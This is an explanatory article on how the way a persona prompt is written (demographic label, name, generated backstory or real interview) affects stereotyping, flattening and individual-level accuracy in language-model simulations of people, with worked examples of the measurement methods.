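# How the way a persona is specified affects stereotyping in language models: labels, names, backstories and interviews

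## Four ways to tell a language model whom to imitate

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model whom to imitate. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. If that text begins "You are a Hispanic woman" and ends with a survey question, the model continues it with a plausible answer, given what its training text contains about Hispanic women. Changing the persona changes the text before the question but not the model itself.

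Researchers describe the person a language model should imitate in four main ways. They can state a group membership outright (a demographic label), use a name that suggests one (an identity-coded name), have a model write a life story (a generated backstory), or paste in the transcript of an interview with a real person (an interview-based simulation).

Since the 2000s, product designers and marketers have written personas, or fictional profiles of typical users, according to *Whose Personae?* (2025) by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues. Early personas drew on surveys, interviews and ethnographic fieldwork, and the expense kept samples small. A language model can answer questions as the person in the profile, cheaply and as often as needed.

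Social scientists use such answers to pilot a questionnaire or an intervention before they recruit human participants. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) lists this application alongside policy and product development. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes a user-testing system that gives a browser-controlling model a persona with an age, gender and income, then has it carry out tasks on a web page to measure how usable the page is. Others use personas for annotation, for example to judge whether a message is offensive. A smaller group of researchers wants to reproduce one particular person.

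Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found four reasons in the literature for mentioning identity in a prompt. Only a member of the group can answer some questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. On other questions, such as immigration, identity is relevant to the opinion. Annotation tasks have partly subjective answers. A researcher may also want a wider range of responses, say about chatbots in therapy. Wang and colleagues point out that this last reason depends on the others, because adding identities widens the range only if identity is relevant to the answer.

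### One person, four prompts

Marisol Hernandez is an invented 52-year-old Hispanic woman who drives a school bus in Pueblo, Colorado. A researcher might want her answer to a question from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization: is a decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion good or bad for society?

The demographic label is the shortest version:

> You are a Hispanic woman.

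The model receives only an ethnicity and a gender, such as "Hispanic woman", and has to fill in her age, work, upbringing and views on religion from what its training text associates with those two words. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, states that playing a demographic persona draws on the statistical stereotypes in the model. Researchers often add attributes such as age or political orientation, which narrows the group without identifying an individual. The same prompt describes a 52-year-old Hispanic woman who never goes to church and one who sings in the church choir, so any difference between their simulated answers is due to chance.

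Researchers sometimes base a label on a real person by copying a survey participant's attributes into the prompt. This is a demographic simulation, and it matters for the comparison because researchers can check the model's answers against the participant's own.

An identity-coded name leaves the group unstated:

> You are Ms. Hernandez.

Here the title signals gender and the surname makes a Hispanic background likely, but the model has to infer the ethnicity and is told nothing else about the person. Wang and colleagues' case for names is that online texts often carry their author's name but rarely their author's race, whereas a phrase like "a Black man" tends to occur in writing about Black men, by anybody. A name such as "Darnell Pierre" might therefore lead the model toward what people with such names have written themselves.

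Names are an unreliable signal, though. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, used surnames that US census data associate with Black Americans, and one model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Many identities, such as having impaired vision, have no typical names. "Ms. Hernandez" also doesn't refer to a specific person, any more than a bare label does.

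A generated backstory is far longer. For a character like Hernandez it might begin:

> I'm in my fifties and I drive a school bus. I grew up in southern Colorado, third of five, and my father worked at the steel mill until the layoffs. We went to Mass every Sunday whether we wanted to or not. I don't go much anymore, but I still cross myself when the roads are icy.

The passage states an age and a job. It also has a voice, and it implies things it does not state, such as a Catholic childhood and a lingering attachment to it. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) produced about 10,000 such stories by prompting a model with the open-ended request "Tell me about yourself." One narrator, a person in their sixties who went hungry as a child, recalls a mother who spent the child's whole allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem.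 A life story may not mention race or income, so Moon and colleagues then gave the model each story, asked it demographic questions, and sampled several answers to each question. They used the distribution of answers to estimate the narrator's likely demographics.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead started with demographic attributes drawn from census data. They then had models add measurable facts such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as politics and hobbies, and finally a free description. One sample profile describes a 27-year-old Asian man who works as a data analyst in Manhattan and taps his feet when he concentrates.

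With a backstory, the model guesses many details about the person before the researcher asks anything. Its later answer can then be consistent with those details, but the model made them up, including the job lost at the steel mill. Li and colleagues therefore treat the writing of the persona as a source of bias, separate from any bias in how the model answers once it has the persona.

An interview-based simulation looks similar on the page. Imagine that an interviewer has asked Hernandez for the story of her life, heard her mention church, and followed up by asking what changed:

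> My mom had us there every Sunday. I quit after the divorce, I got tired of people looking at me. But when my brother was sick it was those same ladies who brought food, like three weeks straight. So, I don't know. I don't go, but I'd hate for it to close.

This excerpt is invented, as is Hernandez. An actual study uses a much longer interview with a real person. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults, who spoke about 6,500 words each on average. The researchers placed the transcript in the prompt, told the model to imitate the speaker, and added the survey questions.

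The excerpt doesn't answer the Pew question, but it shows that Hernandez no longer attends and still values the parish. That gives the model grounds for "somewhat bad" that a label could not have provided. How much is left to fill in depends on what the interviewer covered. Park and colleagues estimate that their transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the items they scored from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and offer a basis for inferring about four in ten. For the rest, the model relies on general knowledge, much as it does with a label, although the transcript gives it far more information about the speaker.

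When a persona is based on a real person, researchers can compare the model's answers with that person's own. They can do this with interview transcripts and also with demographic simulations, because the attributes in those simulations came from a real person. A name chosen from a census list or a backstory sampled from a model doesn't correspond to a particular person, so researchers usually judge these personas by how the portrayal reads or how well a whole set of answers fits a population.

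### Interview form without an interview

The word "interview" means several different things in this literature. Lutz and colleagues compare ordinary instructions with an interview-style format, in which an interviewer asks for the persona's gender and the persona replies that she identifies as female. This format gives the same information as a demographic label in a different layout. They call it interview-based prompting, and in a footnote they distinguish it from the work of Park and colleagues, where the content comes from real conversations.

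Model-written interviews fall between backstories and interviews with real people. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the backstory method by having a model answer a series of interview questions, which yields longer and more consistent life stories. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for running surveys on such backstories, takes its questions from the American Voices Project, a Stanford study of life in the United States. Park and colleagues used a shortened script from the same project to interview real people. A participant's transcript and a model's can therefore open with the same request for a life story and cover the same topics. A finding about one kind of transcript may still not hold for the other, so it has to be tested on both. Findings about either kind are also little evidence of what happens when labels such as "Hispanic" and "female" are simply reworded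 as questions and answers.

### Groups, individuals and users

A pollster who uses a language model to predict how Hispanic women in their fifties divide on the religion question is simulating a group. A researcher who uses one to predict what Marisol Hernandez will say is simulating an individual. If an assistant suggests an afternoon appointment to Hernandez because it has a record that she starts work at five in the morning, it is adapting to a user, which means replying to her rather than answering as she would.

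Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, base the last distinction on whose persona it is, the model's in role-playing or the user's in personalization. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, similarly distinguish personalized agents, which are tools fitted to someone, from personal agents, which replicate that person. They built a personal agent from ten years of an author's private messages and had friends and colleagues chat with both the agent and the author. These judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too small a sample to distinguish the result from guessing. In practice, the same profile may be used both to tailor a system to a user and to imitate that user. In *AI YOU Town*, by Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), a system infers a user's personality from conversation, then uses it to tailor its replies and to run a "digital twin"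 that talks to others on the user's behalf.

Simulating a group is easy to confuse with simulating individuals, since both may use the same prompts and survey questions. Early work aimed to match populations. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the study which introduced the term "silicon samples" for simulated respondents compared overall distributions and did not examine whether simulated answers corresponded to those of individuals.

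A simulation can match a group's totals and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose that of 100 women, 60 call the decline of religion bad and 40 call it good, and that a simulation also produces 60 "bad" and 40 "good" answers. If those answers are assigned to the women at random, about 52 will match, and in the worst arrangement only 20 will. A simulation can also match more individuals while getting the totals wrong. One that answers "bad" for everyone is right about 60 of the women but leaves out the minority view.

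### What can go wrong in a portrayal

Critics of persona prompts use several words for bad portrayals, and the words are not interchangeable.

*Stereotyping* means attributing to a person the traits that people broadly associate with their group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) add that stereotypes reinforce existing social hierarchies, and stress that the traits can sound like compliments. In their examples, GPT-4 describes itself as an Asian woman with almond-shaped eyes, a petite frame and an air of quiet strength, and as a white man with pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen.

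A *caricature* exaggerates the traits associated with a group at the expense of the person's other traits and the topic being discussed. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 respond on the topic of computers and electronics. The simulated "person" discussed the topic, while the simulated nonbinary person focused on identity and activism. Some influence of the persona is legitimate because opinions differ between groups, but talk about identity shouldn't replace the answer. Caricatures often contain stereotypes, but Cheng, Piccardi and Yang consider a one-dimensional portrayal harmful even without them.

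*Flattening* means that the simulated members of a group vary less than its real members. If 100 simulated Hispanic women all call the decline of religion "somewhat bad" and cite family tradition, while 100 real ones disagree with each other, the simulation has flattened the group, even if each answer is reasonable on its own. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for producing more likely text and so discourages it from expressing the less common views within a group.

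Wang and colleagues use *misportrayal* to mean a portrayal that is closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say about themselves. They asked GPT-4 to give views on immigration as a person with impaired vision. The response said that the speaker might see the issue differently because they couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which reads like a sighted person's idea of how blindness affects political views.

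Wang and colleagues also worry that specifying a persona by race or gender treats that attribute as the difference that matters, even when the model answers well. They suggest using other attributes where possible, such as behavior or political orientation.

### How researchers specify personas in practice

Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 at leading conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. They sort the personas into five types. Two are role-play statements, one in the first person ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids.") and one in the second ("You are politically conservative"). The other three are bare preferences, such as a love of Disney World, personas derived from records of conversations, and tables of survey responses. The typology has no separate category for generated life stories or long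 interviews.

Only 22 of the papers (35%) explicitly discuss whether their personas are representative of anyone, and discussing representativeness is less than testing it. In 27 papers (43%), the target is an undifferentiated "general population", which leaves little to test against. Gender is the attribute that papers name most often (25 papers), followed by age (19) and race or ethnicity (17); disability appears in 5. A third of the studies reuse an existing persona data set unchanged, and 38 papers (60%) rely on artificial settings that hardly resemble the way people use language models, for instance by inserting survey traits into the prompt.

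Batzner and colleagues searched for the word "persona" in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed studies that use other terms, especially in social science and marketing. They also left out preprints and workshop papers. Their figures combine different kinds of research, and the largest share of the corpus, 44%, concerns personalization, where the persona often describes the user. An unrepresentative set of personas does less harm there than in a study that uses model output as a substitute for a survey.

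Representativeness, moreover, concerns the whole set of personas, and a well-balanced set can still consist of poor portrayals. Better portrayals, in turn, may not improve prediction. Replacing "a Hispanic woman" with "Ms. Hernandez" could remove clichés about heritage from the answers, but the model would still have no information to distinguish Marisol Hernandez from everyone else with her surname. A comparison of the four specifications therefore needs separate evidence on which one reduces caricature and related faults of portrayal, and which one improves individual-level accuracy, the match between a simulation's answers and those of the specific person it represents.

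## How stereotyping and accuracy about individuals are measured

Researchers usually judge how a model portrays a persona from free text, such as a self-description written in the persona's voice. They judge the model's predictions from its answers to questions with fixed options. Each measure detects only some faults, so most studies report several.

### Finding stereotypes in free text

Counting words from a list of known stereotypes, the obvious way to measure stereotyping, can give misleading results. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues used lists that psychologists had compiled for Black and white Americans. "Tall" and "athletic" are on the list for Black people, but GPT-3.5 also used them for white personas, so its white personas scored higher on Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. The list also lacked the words about strength and resilience that recurred in portrayals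 of Black women.

Their alternative, called marked words, needs no list. It relies on the observation from linguistics that speakers tend to mention a person's group when it isn't the dominant one ("a Black lawyer") and to leave it out otherwise. The procedure has five steps.

1. Ask a model for many self-descriptions per group, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Cheng and colleagues collected 90 from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender.
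2. Choose the "unmarked" groups to compare against, in this case white people and men.
3. For each word, calculate its odds (its occurrences divided by the number of all other words) in the group's texts and in the comparison texts, then take the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Word frequencies from the rest of the collection steady the estimate, so that a rare word doesn't look distinctive because it happened to occur twice.
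4. Divide the result by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and keep the words that score above 1.96, a conventional threshold for statistical significance.
5. For a combined group such as Asian women, keep only the words that pass against both white personas and male personas.

The remaining words are distinctive but may be harmless. Lutz and colleagues, who count marked words to compare prompts, also note this. Someone still has to read the list and connect its words to documented stereotypes. The method also ignores context, so "I am not submissive" counts as a use of "submissive". More words pass the threshold in larger collections of text, so counts are comparable only between collections of similar size. The researcher also has to decide in advance which groups are the default.

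A related test is to train a classifier to guess the group from the text. Cheng and colleagues first delete pronouns and explicit mentions of race or gender, and reduce each text to its word frequencies. They then train it on 80% of the texts and measure how often it guesses correctly on the other 20%. Lutz and colleagues treat high accuracy as a warning sign because there is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish real people's self-descriptions.

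High accuracy shows that the texts differ, but not how, because frequent mentions of freckles could help the classifier as much as a demeaning cliché. Accuracy also depends on the task. A classifier that decides whether a text belongs to one particular group out of 15 equally large ones can be right 93% of the time by always answering no.

Researchers use sentence embeddings to measure flattening, the loss of variety within a group, because marked words and classifiers only compare groups with each other. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The average distance over all pairs of texts in a group measures the group's diversity. A simulated group is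 flatter than the real group if its average is lower.

Wang and colleagues also use embeddings to detect misportrayal. For each model response, they find the closest text by a human member of the group and the closest text by an outsider imitating the group. They count the responses as misportrayal if the outsiders' texts are closer on average.

Average distance can hide how answers vary, because two clusters of near-identical answers may have the same average as a wide spread of opinions. Incoherent text can also score as varied. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random the output is, the share of unusual word sequences eventually matched that of human writing, but by then the text was incoherent. Their embedding measures still showed less diversity than in the human responses. They therefore use four measures of flattening and six of misportrayal, and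 put more trust in a finding when different measures agree.

### Testing for caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues count a simulation as a caricature only if the persona is recognizable in the text (individuation) and its typical features crowd out the topic (exaggeration). A difference from other simulations is therefore not enough to establish caricature.

For the simulated nonbinary person writing about computers, the researchers generate 100 texts and two sets for comparison. In the first comparison set, an unspecified "person" writes about computers. In the second, a nonbinary person writes with no topic in the prompt.

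To measure individuation, a classifier learns from text embeddings to distinguish the nonbinary person's texts about computers from the unspecified person's. If its accuracy is near 50%, which is chance, the simulation is not a caricature and the procedure stops.

If the classifier succeeds, the researchers turn to exaggeration. With the same log-odds method as in *Marked Personas*, they find the words that are typical of the persona without a topic and the words that are typical of the topic without a persona. They average the embeddings of each set of words and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is an axis that runs from "about computers" to "about being nonbinary". Each set of texts then gets a position c on the axis, which is the average cosine between its embeddings and the axis, and the score is:

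exaggeration = (c of the simulation − c of the unspecified person) ÷ (c of the persona without a topic − c of the unspecified person)

A score of 0 means the simulation reads like an unspecified person writing about computers, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona writing without a topic. If the three positions were 0.1 for the simulation, −0.2 for the unspecified person and 0.4 for the persona without a topic, the score would be 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

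Because all of these texts come from the same model, the score can't show whether real nonbinary people would bring up their identity when discussing computers. Models also tend to portray the unspecified "person" as white, Western and male, so it isn't neutral either. A text can also contain a stereotype without being a caricature in this sense. Cheng and colleagues found simulated online forum posts in which women were delighted with a new vacuum cleaner. Simulations of other personas didn't dwell on housework in this way, yet the women's exaggeration scores were low.

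### Scoring answers against real people

When a simulation represents a real person, the simplest score is the share of questions on which it gives exactly the same answer as that person. Park and colleagues calculate this share for each participant and average it across participants. The score suits questions whose options have no order, such as religious affiliation. On an ordered scale, it gives no credit for a close answer. If the person chose "strongly agree", then "agree" counts as just as wrong as "strongly disagree".

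Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give credit for near misses. They study digital twins, which are simulations of one real individual built from extensive data about that person. If x is the person's answer and y is the twin's, their score for a question is:

accuracy = 1 − (average of |x − y| over all people) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

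On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. A twin that is always one point off would score 83% by this formula but 0% on exact matches, so "accuracy" in one study may not be comparable with "accuracy" in another. Some results are given as mean absolute error, for which lower is better.

Both scores can be higher for a simulation that never gives the minority answer. In the earlier example of 100 women who divide 60 to 40, giving everyone the majority answer scores 60%, while drawing each answer at the true rate scores 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Without information about individuals, a simulation gets the best score by always giving the most common answer.

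Two measures of the whole set of answers show the missing variety. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the smallest total shift that would turn one distribution of answers into the other. Each shift is the share of people moved multiplied by the number of steps they move on the scale. The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so a value below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little. The table applies both measures to the example and adds a third simulation, which predicts yes for 60 people, correctly for 50 of them.

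| Simulation | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 60% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Random draws at the true rate | 52% on average | about 0 | about 1 |
| Yes for 60 people, 50 of them correctly | 80% | 0 | 1 |

The second and third simulations score the same on the last two measures, because neither measure depends on who gave which answer. The overall ratio can also be good even when answers within each group are flattened. If every simulated woman answers 5 and every simulated man answers 3, the overall spread may be realistic even though there is no spread among women. The ratio therefore has to be calculated within groups as well.

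A simulation may match the distribution of answers to every question and still overstate how closely people's opinions on different questions are related. To detect this, Park and colleagues compare how strongly answers to different questions correlate among participants and among their simulations.

### Two kinds of correlation

Peng and colleagues illustrate another weakness of accuracy with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so both models have an accuracy of 0.833, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

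Correlation across people captures this difference by measuring, for one question, whether the people with higher real answers also have higher simulated answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report it beside accuracy for this reason in *Synthetic Personalities*. However, correlation ignores the level of the answers. Predictions of 5 and 7 would also rank the two people correctly, but would be three points too high for each.

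Other studies calculate the correlation across questions for one person, which is a much easier test. Suppose one person answers three questions with 1, 4 and 6, another answers 3, 5 and 7, and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both. The correlation across the three questions is 0.99 for the first person and 1 for the second, even though the simulation doesn't distinguish between them. It only has to predict which questions tend to get high answers from everybody. The correlation across people is undefined for each question because the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

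They point out that Park and colleagues computed their correlations across questions, so the much higher values in that study are not comparable with their own. On the personality test, each of those correlations covers only five trait scores. Correlations should not be averaged directly, so both teams convert each r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), take the mean, and convert back.

### Allowing for people's inconsistency

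People don't always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues gave participants the same questions again after two weeks, and their preregistered score divides the simulation's accuracy by the share of answers that the participant repeated:

normalized accuracy = accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

If people repeat 80% of their answers and a simulation matches 70%, its normalized accuracy is 0.875 (70/80). If the most common answer is right 60% of the time, giving that answer to everyone has a normalized accuracy of 0.75 without any knowledge of individuals. The simulation has covered only half of the distance from 60% to 80%, so 0.875 doesn't mean it is 87.5% of the way to a perfect copy. The 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper reports the raw accuracy and the retest figure side by side in the main text and moves the ratio to a supplementary table.

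A simulation's accuracy could in principle exceed people's test-retest agreement (how consistently they repeat their own answers), which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe as a ceiling. If an undecided person says yes with a probability of 80% each time, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a simulation that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. Test-retest agreement is better understood as a benchmark for how noisy the answers are.

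### What a score has to beat

An accuracy of 60% or 0.75 is hard to interpret by itself. If real answers on a seven-point scale are spread evenly from 1 to 7, random answers have an expected accuracy of 0.62 under Peng and colleagues' formula, and answering 4 for everybody scores 0.71. Four baselines help to show what contributes to a score.

Random guessing provides a baseline that accounts for question format, since guessing is easier with two options than with seven. Always choosing the most common answer shows how accurate a researcher could be by knowing only the majority view on each question. On the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues score, random guessing is right 35% of the time and the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. This second baseline is demanding because it uses the real answers of the sample it predicts, which a prompted simulation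 never receives. Park and colleagues therefore also test the most common answers from an earlier national survey, which do slightly worse.

Researchers can measure what general knowledge contributes by testing a model that is told nothing about the person. Peng and colleagues call this an empty persona and use the same prompt for every participant. Its answers can still have a correlation slightly above zero with people's answers, because participants in an experiment may see different versions of a question and the model's answers change with the version.

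The comparison with a model told only demographics matters most for digital twins and interviews. If a simulation given hours of personal material does no better than one given a few demographic attributes, the material has not helped it distinguish people in the same group. Studies differ in which attributes they give the demographics-only model. Park and colleagues use five, including ideology and party, while Peng and colleagues use 14, including income, religion and employment.

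The demographic baseline also provides a way to measure stereotyping without free text. Peng and colleagues check whether a full twin's answers are closer to the real person's or to those of the demographics-only twin. If they are closer to the demographics-only twin's, this suggests that the model is relying on the person's demographic group. The evidence is imperfect because both twins run on the same model and share its general habits, and because a prediction from demographics is sometimes correct.

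### Can people judge what is a stereotype?

Marked words and gaps between groups need interpretation, and even a large number of people asked to interpret them may be swayed by stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues warn in *CoMPosT* against judging a simulation by whether it seems believable, because psychologists have found that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with.

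An audit from November 2026 supports this. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated people chose between two actions in everyday situations, with 20 personas for each race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers searched for situations in which the groups chose differently and found 506. They then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases drawn from 306 of these situations and asked which case in each pair deserved priority in a review for AI bias. The participants made 8,010 choices.

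In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared of anyone at the door, while another thought it fitted how a woman would behave. In another case, male personas called a child's caregiver more often than female personas did, and a participant doubted the numbers because of the stereotype that women are "more attentive to children's needs".

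Few of the 451 written explanations that the researchers analyzed used such reasoning. Thirteen endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and nine rejected one because it contradicted a stereotype. The participants were also ranking cases for review, not deciding whether each case was a stereotype. Still, on pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, two participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Combining everyone's choices produced a ranking with more clear winners and losers than random choices would, so the crowd's judgments contain some information about what people find troubling.

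Human raters can't settle what counts as a stereotype, because they may find a familiar stereotype realistic. Alexander and colleagues advise against tuning simulations until a crowd finds them realistic. They recommend checking the variety within each group and asking whether a person's identity is a legitimate reason for the decision. In one of their cases, all 20 nonbinary personas at an event made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one. Some participants found this believable, and the case ranked 276th of 306.

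## Labels and names compared with what people write about themselves

Most of the text measures described so far compare a model's writing with other writing by the same model. Wang and colleagues instead compared models' writing with texts by members of a group and by outsiders imitating them, to test whether demographic labels lead models to misportray the group.

### Why a label might produce an outsider's view

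Like their case for names, their argument starts from the premise that web text rarely records its author's race or other group memberships. Most of what Asian Americans write, for example, doesn't mention that they are Asian, so a model has little basis for connecting it with the words "an Asian person". The model learns what to associate with those words from texts that contain them, and people who aren't Asian may have written at least as many of these texts as Asian people did. A demographic label should therefore tend to make the model misportray the group.

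Wang and colleagues also argue that the training objective favors common answers and that an identity prompt presents race or gender as the difference that matters. They conclude that newer models won't easily overcome these problems if developers keep training on web text in the same way. They don't extend this prediction to models that learn from human feedback during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or from a new corpus that links each text to its author's identity.

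Wang and colleagues don't measure how much of the writing about a group comes from outsiders, and other evidence on this is indirect. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) describes a corpus of millions of documents by more than 150,000 authors. Its creators built it because they knew of no similar cleaned dataset. They started from datasets with anonymous user identifiers, which link texts by the same person but don't indicate that person's race or gender.

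Some people state their identity when they write. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, collected about 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit forums, including some for blind and deaf users. They filtered out posts by relatives, doctors and scientists, who also post there.

### Members, imitators and models

Wang and colleagues studied 16 identities in the United States. The identities cover race (Black, white and Asian people), gender (women, men and non-binary people), combinations of the two (Black men, Black women, white men and white women), generation (Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z) and disability (people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities). For each identity, 100 members and 100 outsiders took part, for a total of 3,200 participants.

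One question was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, and two others were about political opinions. The researchers chose the political topics by using a 2022 election survey to find the issues on which answers depended most on the attribute being studied. For example, participants in the disability studies wrote about immigration and climate change, and participants in the race studies wrote about healthcare and criminal justice. The race and gender studies also included annotation tasks. People of different races explained whether they found three messages toxic, and people of different genders rephrased complaints positively.

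Participants and models answered in free text. Participants then placed most of their own answers on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers after seeing three examples the researchers had written. Before comparing texts, the researchers deleted phrases that name the group, so that two answers would not look alike just because both contained "as a woman".

The researchers queried Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in July and August 2023. All four models are now several generations old. The researchers gave each model the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America" and collected 100 answers from it for each combination of question and identity.

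### Which groups the models misportrayed

Each identity has 24 comparisons on the question about living with that identity, from six measures of similarity and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

The two political questions give 48 comparisons per identity. The models' responses were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for white people.

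Wang and colleagues hypothesize that misportrayal arises where outsiders mention a group more often than its members do. They suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, while other people do mention it. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

Misportrayal did not appear in the annotation tasks, where neither people's nor models' answers varied much between groups. In a later study of such tasks, *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings by members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the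 average of three to five women's own ratings. But because the tasks call for a group average, a model can do well without reproducing any of the disagreement within the group.

For the open questions, 18 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be, because the six measures score the same answers. Members and outsiders also wrote similar texts in many cases, and a model can be significantly closer to one set even when the two sets hardly differ.

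Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read the answers about living with an identity for four groups and judged that 8 of the 100 outsiders imitating women had used one, compared with none of the women. For non-binary people, the researcher judged that 6 outsiders and 2 members had. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these texts out, so they left them in. A few such texts could skew the measures based on the closest human text, because the closest match to a model's answer may be something another model wrote.

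Outsiders tended to describe life in a racial group as harder than its members did, and the models described it as harder still. A model that exaggerates hardship for any reason will be closer to people who also exaggerate it. The models' similarity to outsiders is therefore consistent with the training-data argument but could have another cause.

### Names instead of labels

If a name leads a model toward what people with such names have written, a name should produce answers closer to group members' own accounts than a label does. Wang and colleagues tested this with two names for each of four groups. They chose names that are distinctive of each group in US census data and avoided the names of well-known people.

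| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| Black women | Ebony Washington, Imani Pierre |
| Black men | Darnell Pierre, DeShawn Washington |
| White women | Emily Miller, Molly Cook |
| White men | Connor Miller, Jake Cook |

Using names instead of labels often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote about themselves, both on the question about living with the identity and on the political questions. There were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men, and many answers were still closer to what outsiders wrote. Names made less difference for white men and women.

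The training-data argument doesn't explain the weak result for white personas. "A white person" was the label with the clearest misportrayal on the question about identity, so by that argument, replacing such labels with names should have helped white personas at least as much as Black ones. The comparison is loose, since the names test covered white men and white women separately.

Two names per group are also too few to separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name. The prompts with names used a different instruction, "You are [name]. Speak exactly like you are [name]," so part of the gain may come from the new wording. Lutz and colleagues also tested names and formats, but had no human-written texts for comparison.

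A name can suggest more than race and gender. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, ten volunteers rated 30 names without any other information. They recognized the intended race in every rating and the intended gender in 97%. They also associated Black-coded names with lower socioeconomic status in 56% of ratings, but never did so with white-coded names. They read Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings. If a model makes the same inference, it may portray "Ms. Hernandez," a school bus driver from Pueblo, as an immigrant, although she could have been born there. The prompt "a Hispanic woman" may lead to the same guess, but a researcher who replaces a label with a name can't assume that the model will infer the same things from both.

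For many identities, researchers have no suitable names to use. Surnames pass down through families and first names follow a community's customs, so both can indicate ancestry. Parents also usually choose a first name according to a baby's sex. But impaired vision, ADHD and non-binary identities occur in families of every background, and often nobody knows about them when the child is named. Using names therefore does not solve the problem for two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

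### Less variety than among real people

All four models made members of a group seem more alike than they are on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the scale's five points. When writing about being non-binary, the models often described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group used "they". But one participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

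Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is based on the training objective, is incomplete. Models are usually trained with cross-entropy, where the penalty for a piece of text is −ln q and q is the probability the model gave it. Suppose that in some context 60% of authors call the decline of religion bad and 40% call it good. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67, lower than the 0.98 for a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A model that fits its training text well should therefore reproduce the minority view 40% of the time.

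Later training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers people prefer, is a plausible cause of this flatness. Wang and colleagues suspect that it affected the GPT models. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flatter than people's, although its developers had removed moralizing answers from its training data.

Two later studies suggest that models trained with a likelihood objective can still give varied responses. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that models gave advice in a wider range of styles after training to imitate human replies, which normally uses such an objective. However, the models gave gloomy replies in some situations where people had answered stoically, and the styles of advice were not tied to demographic groups.

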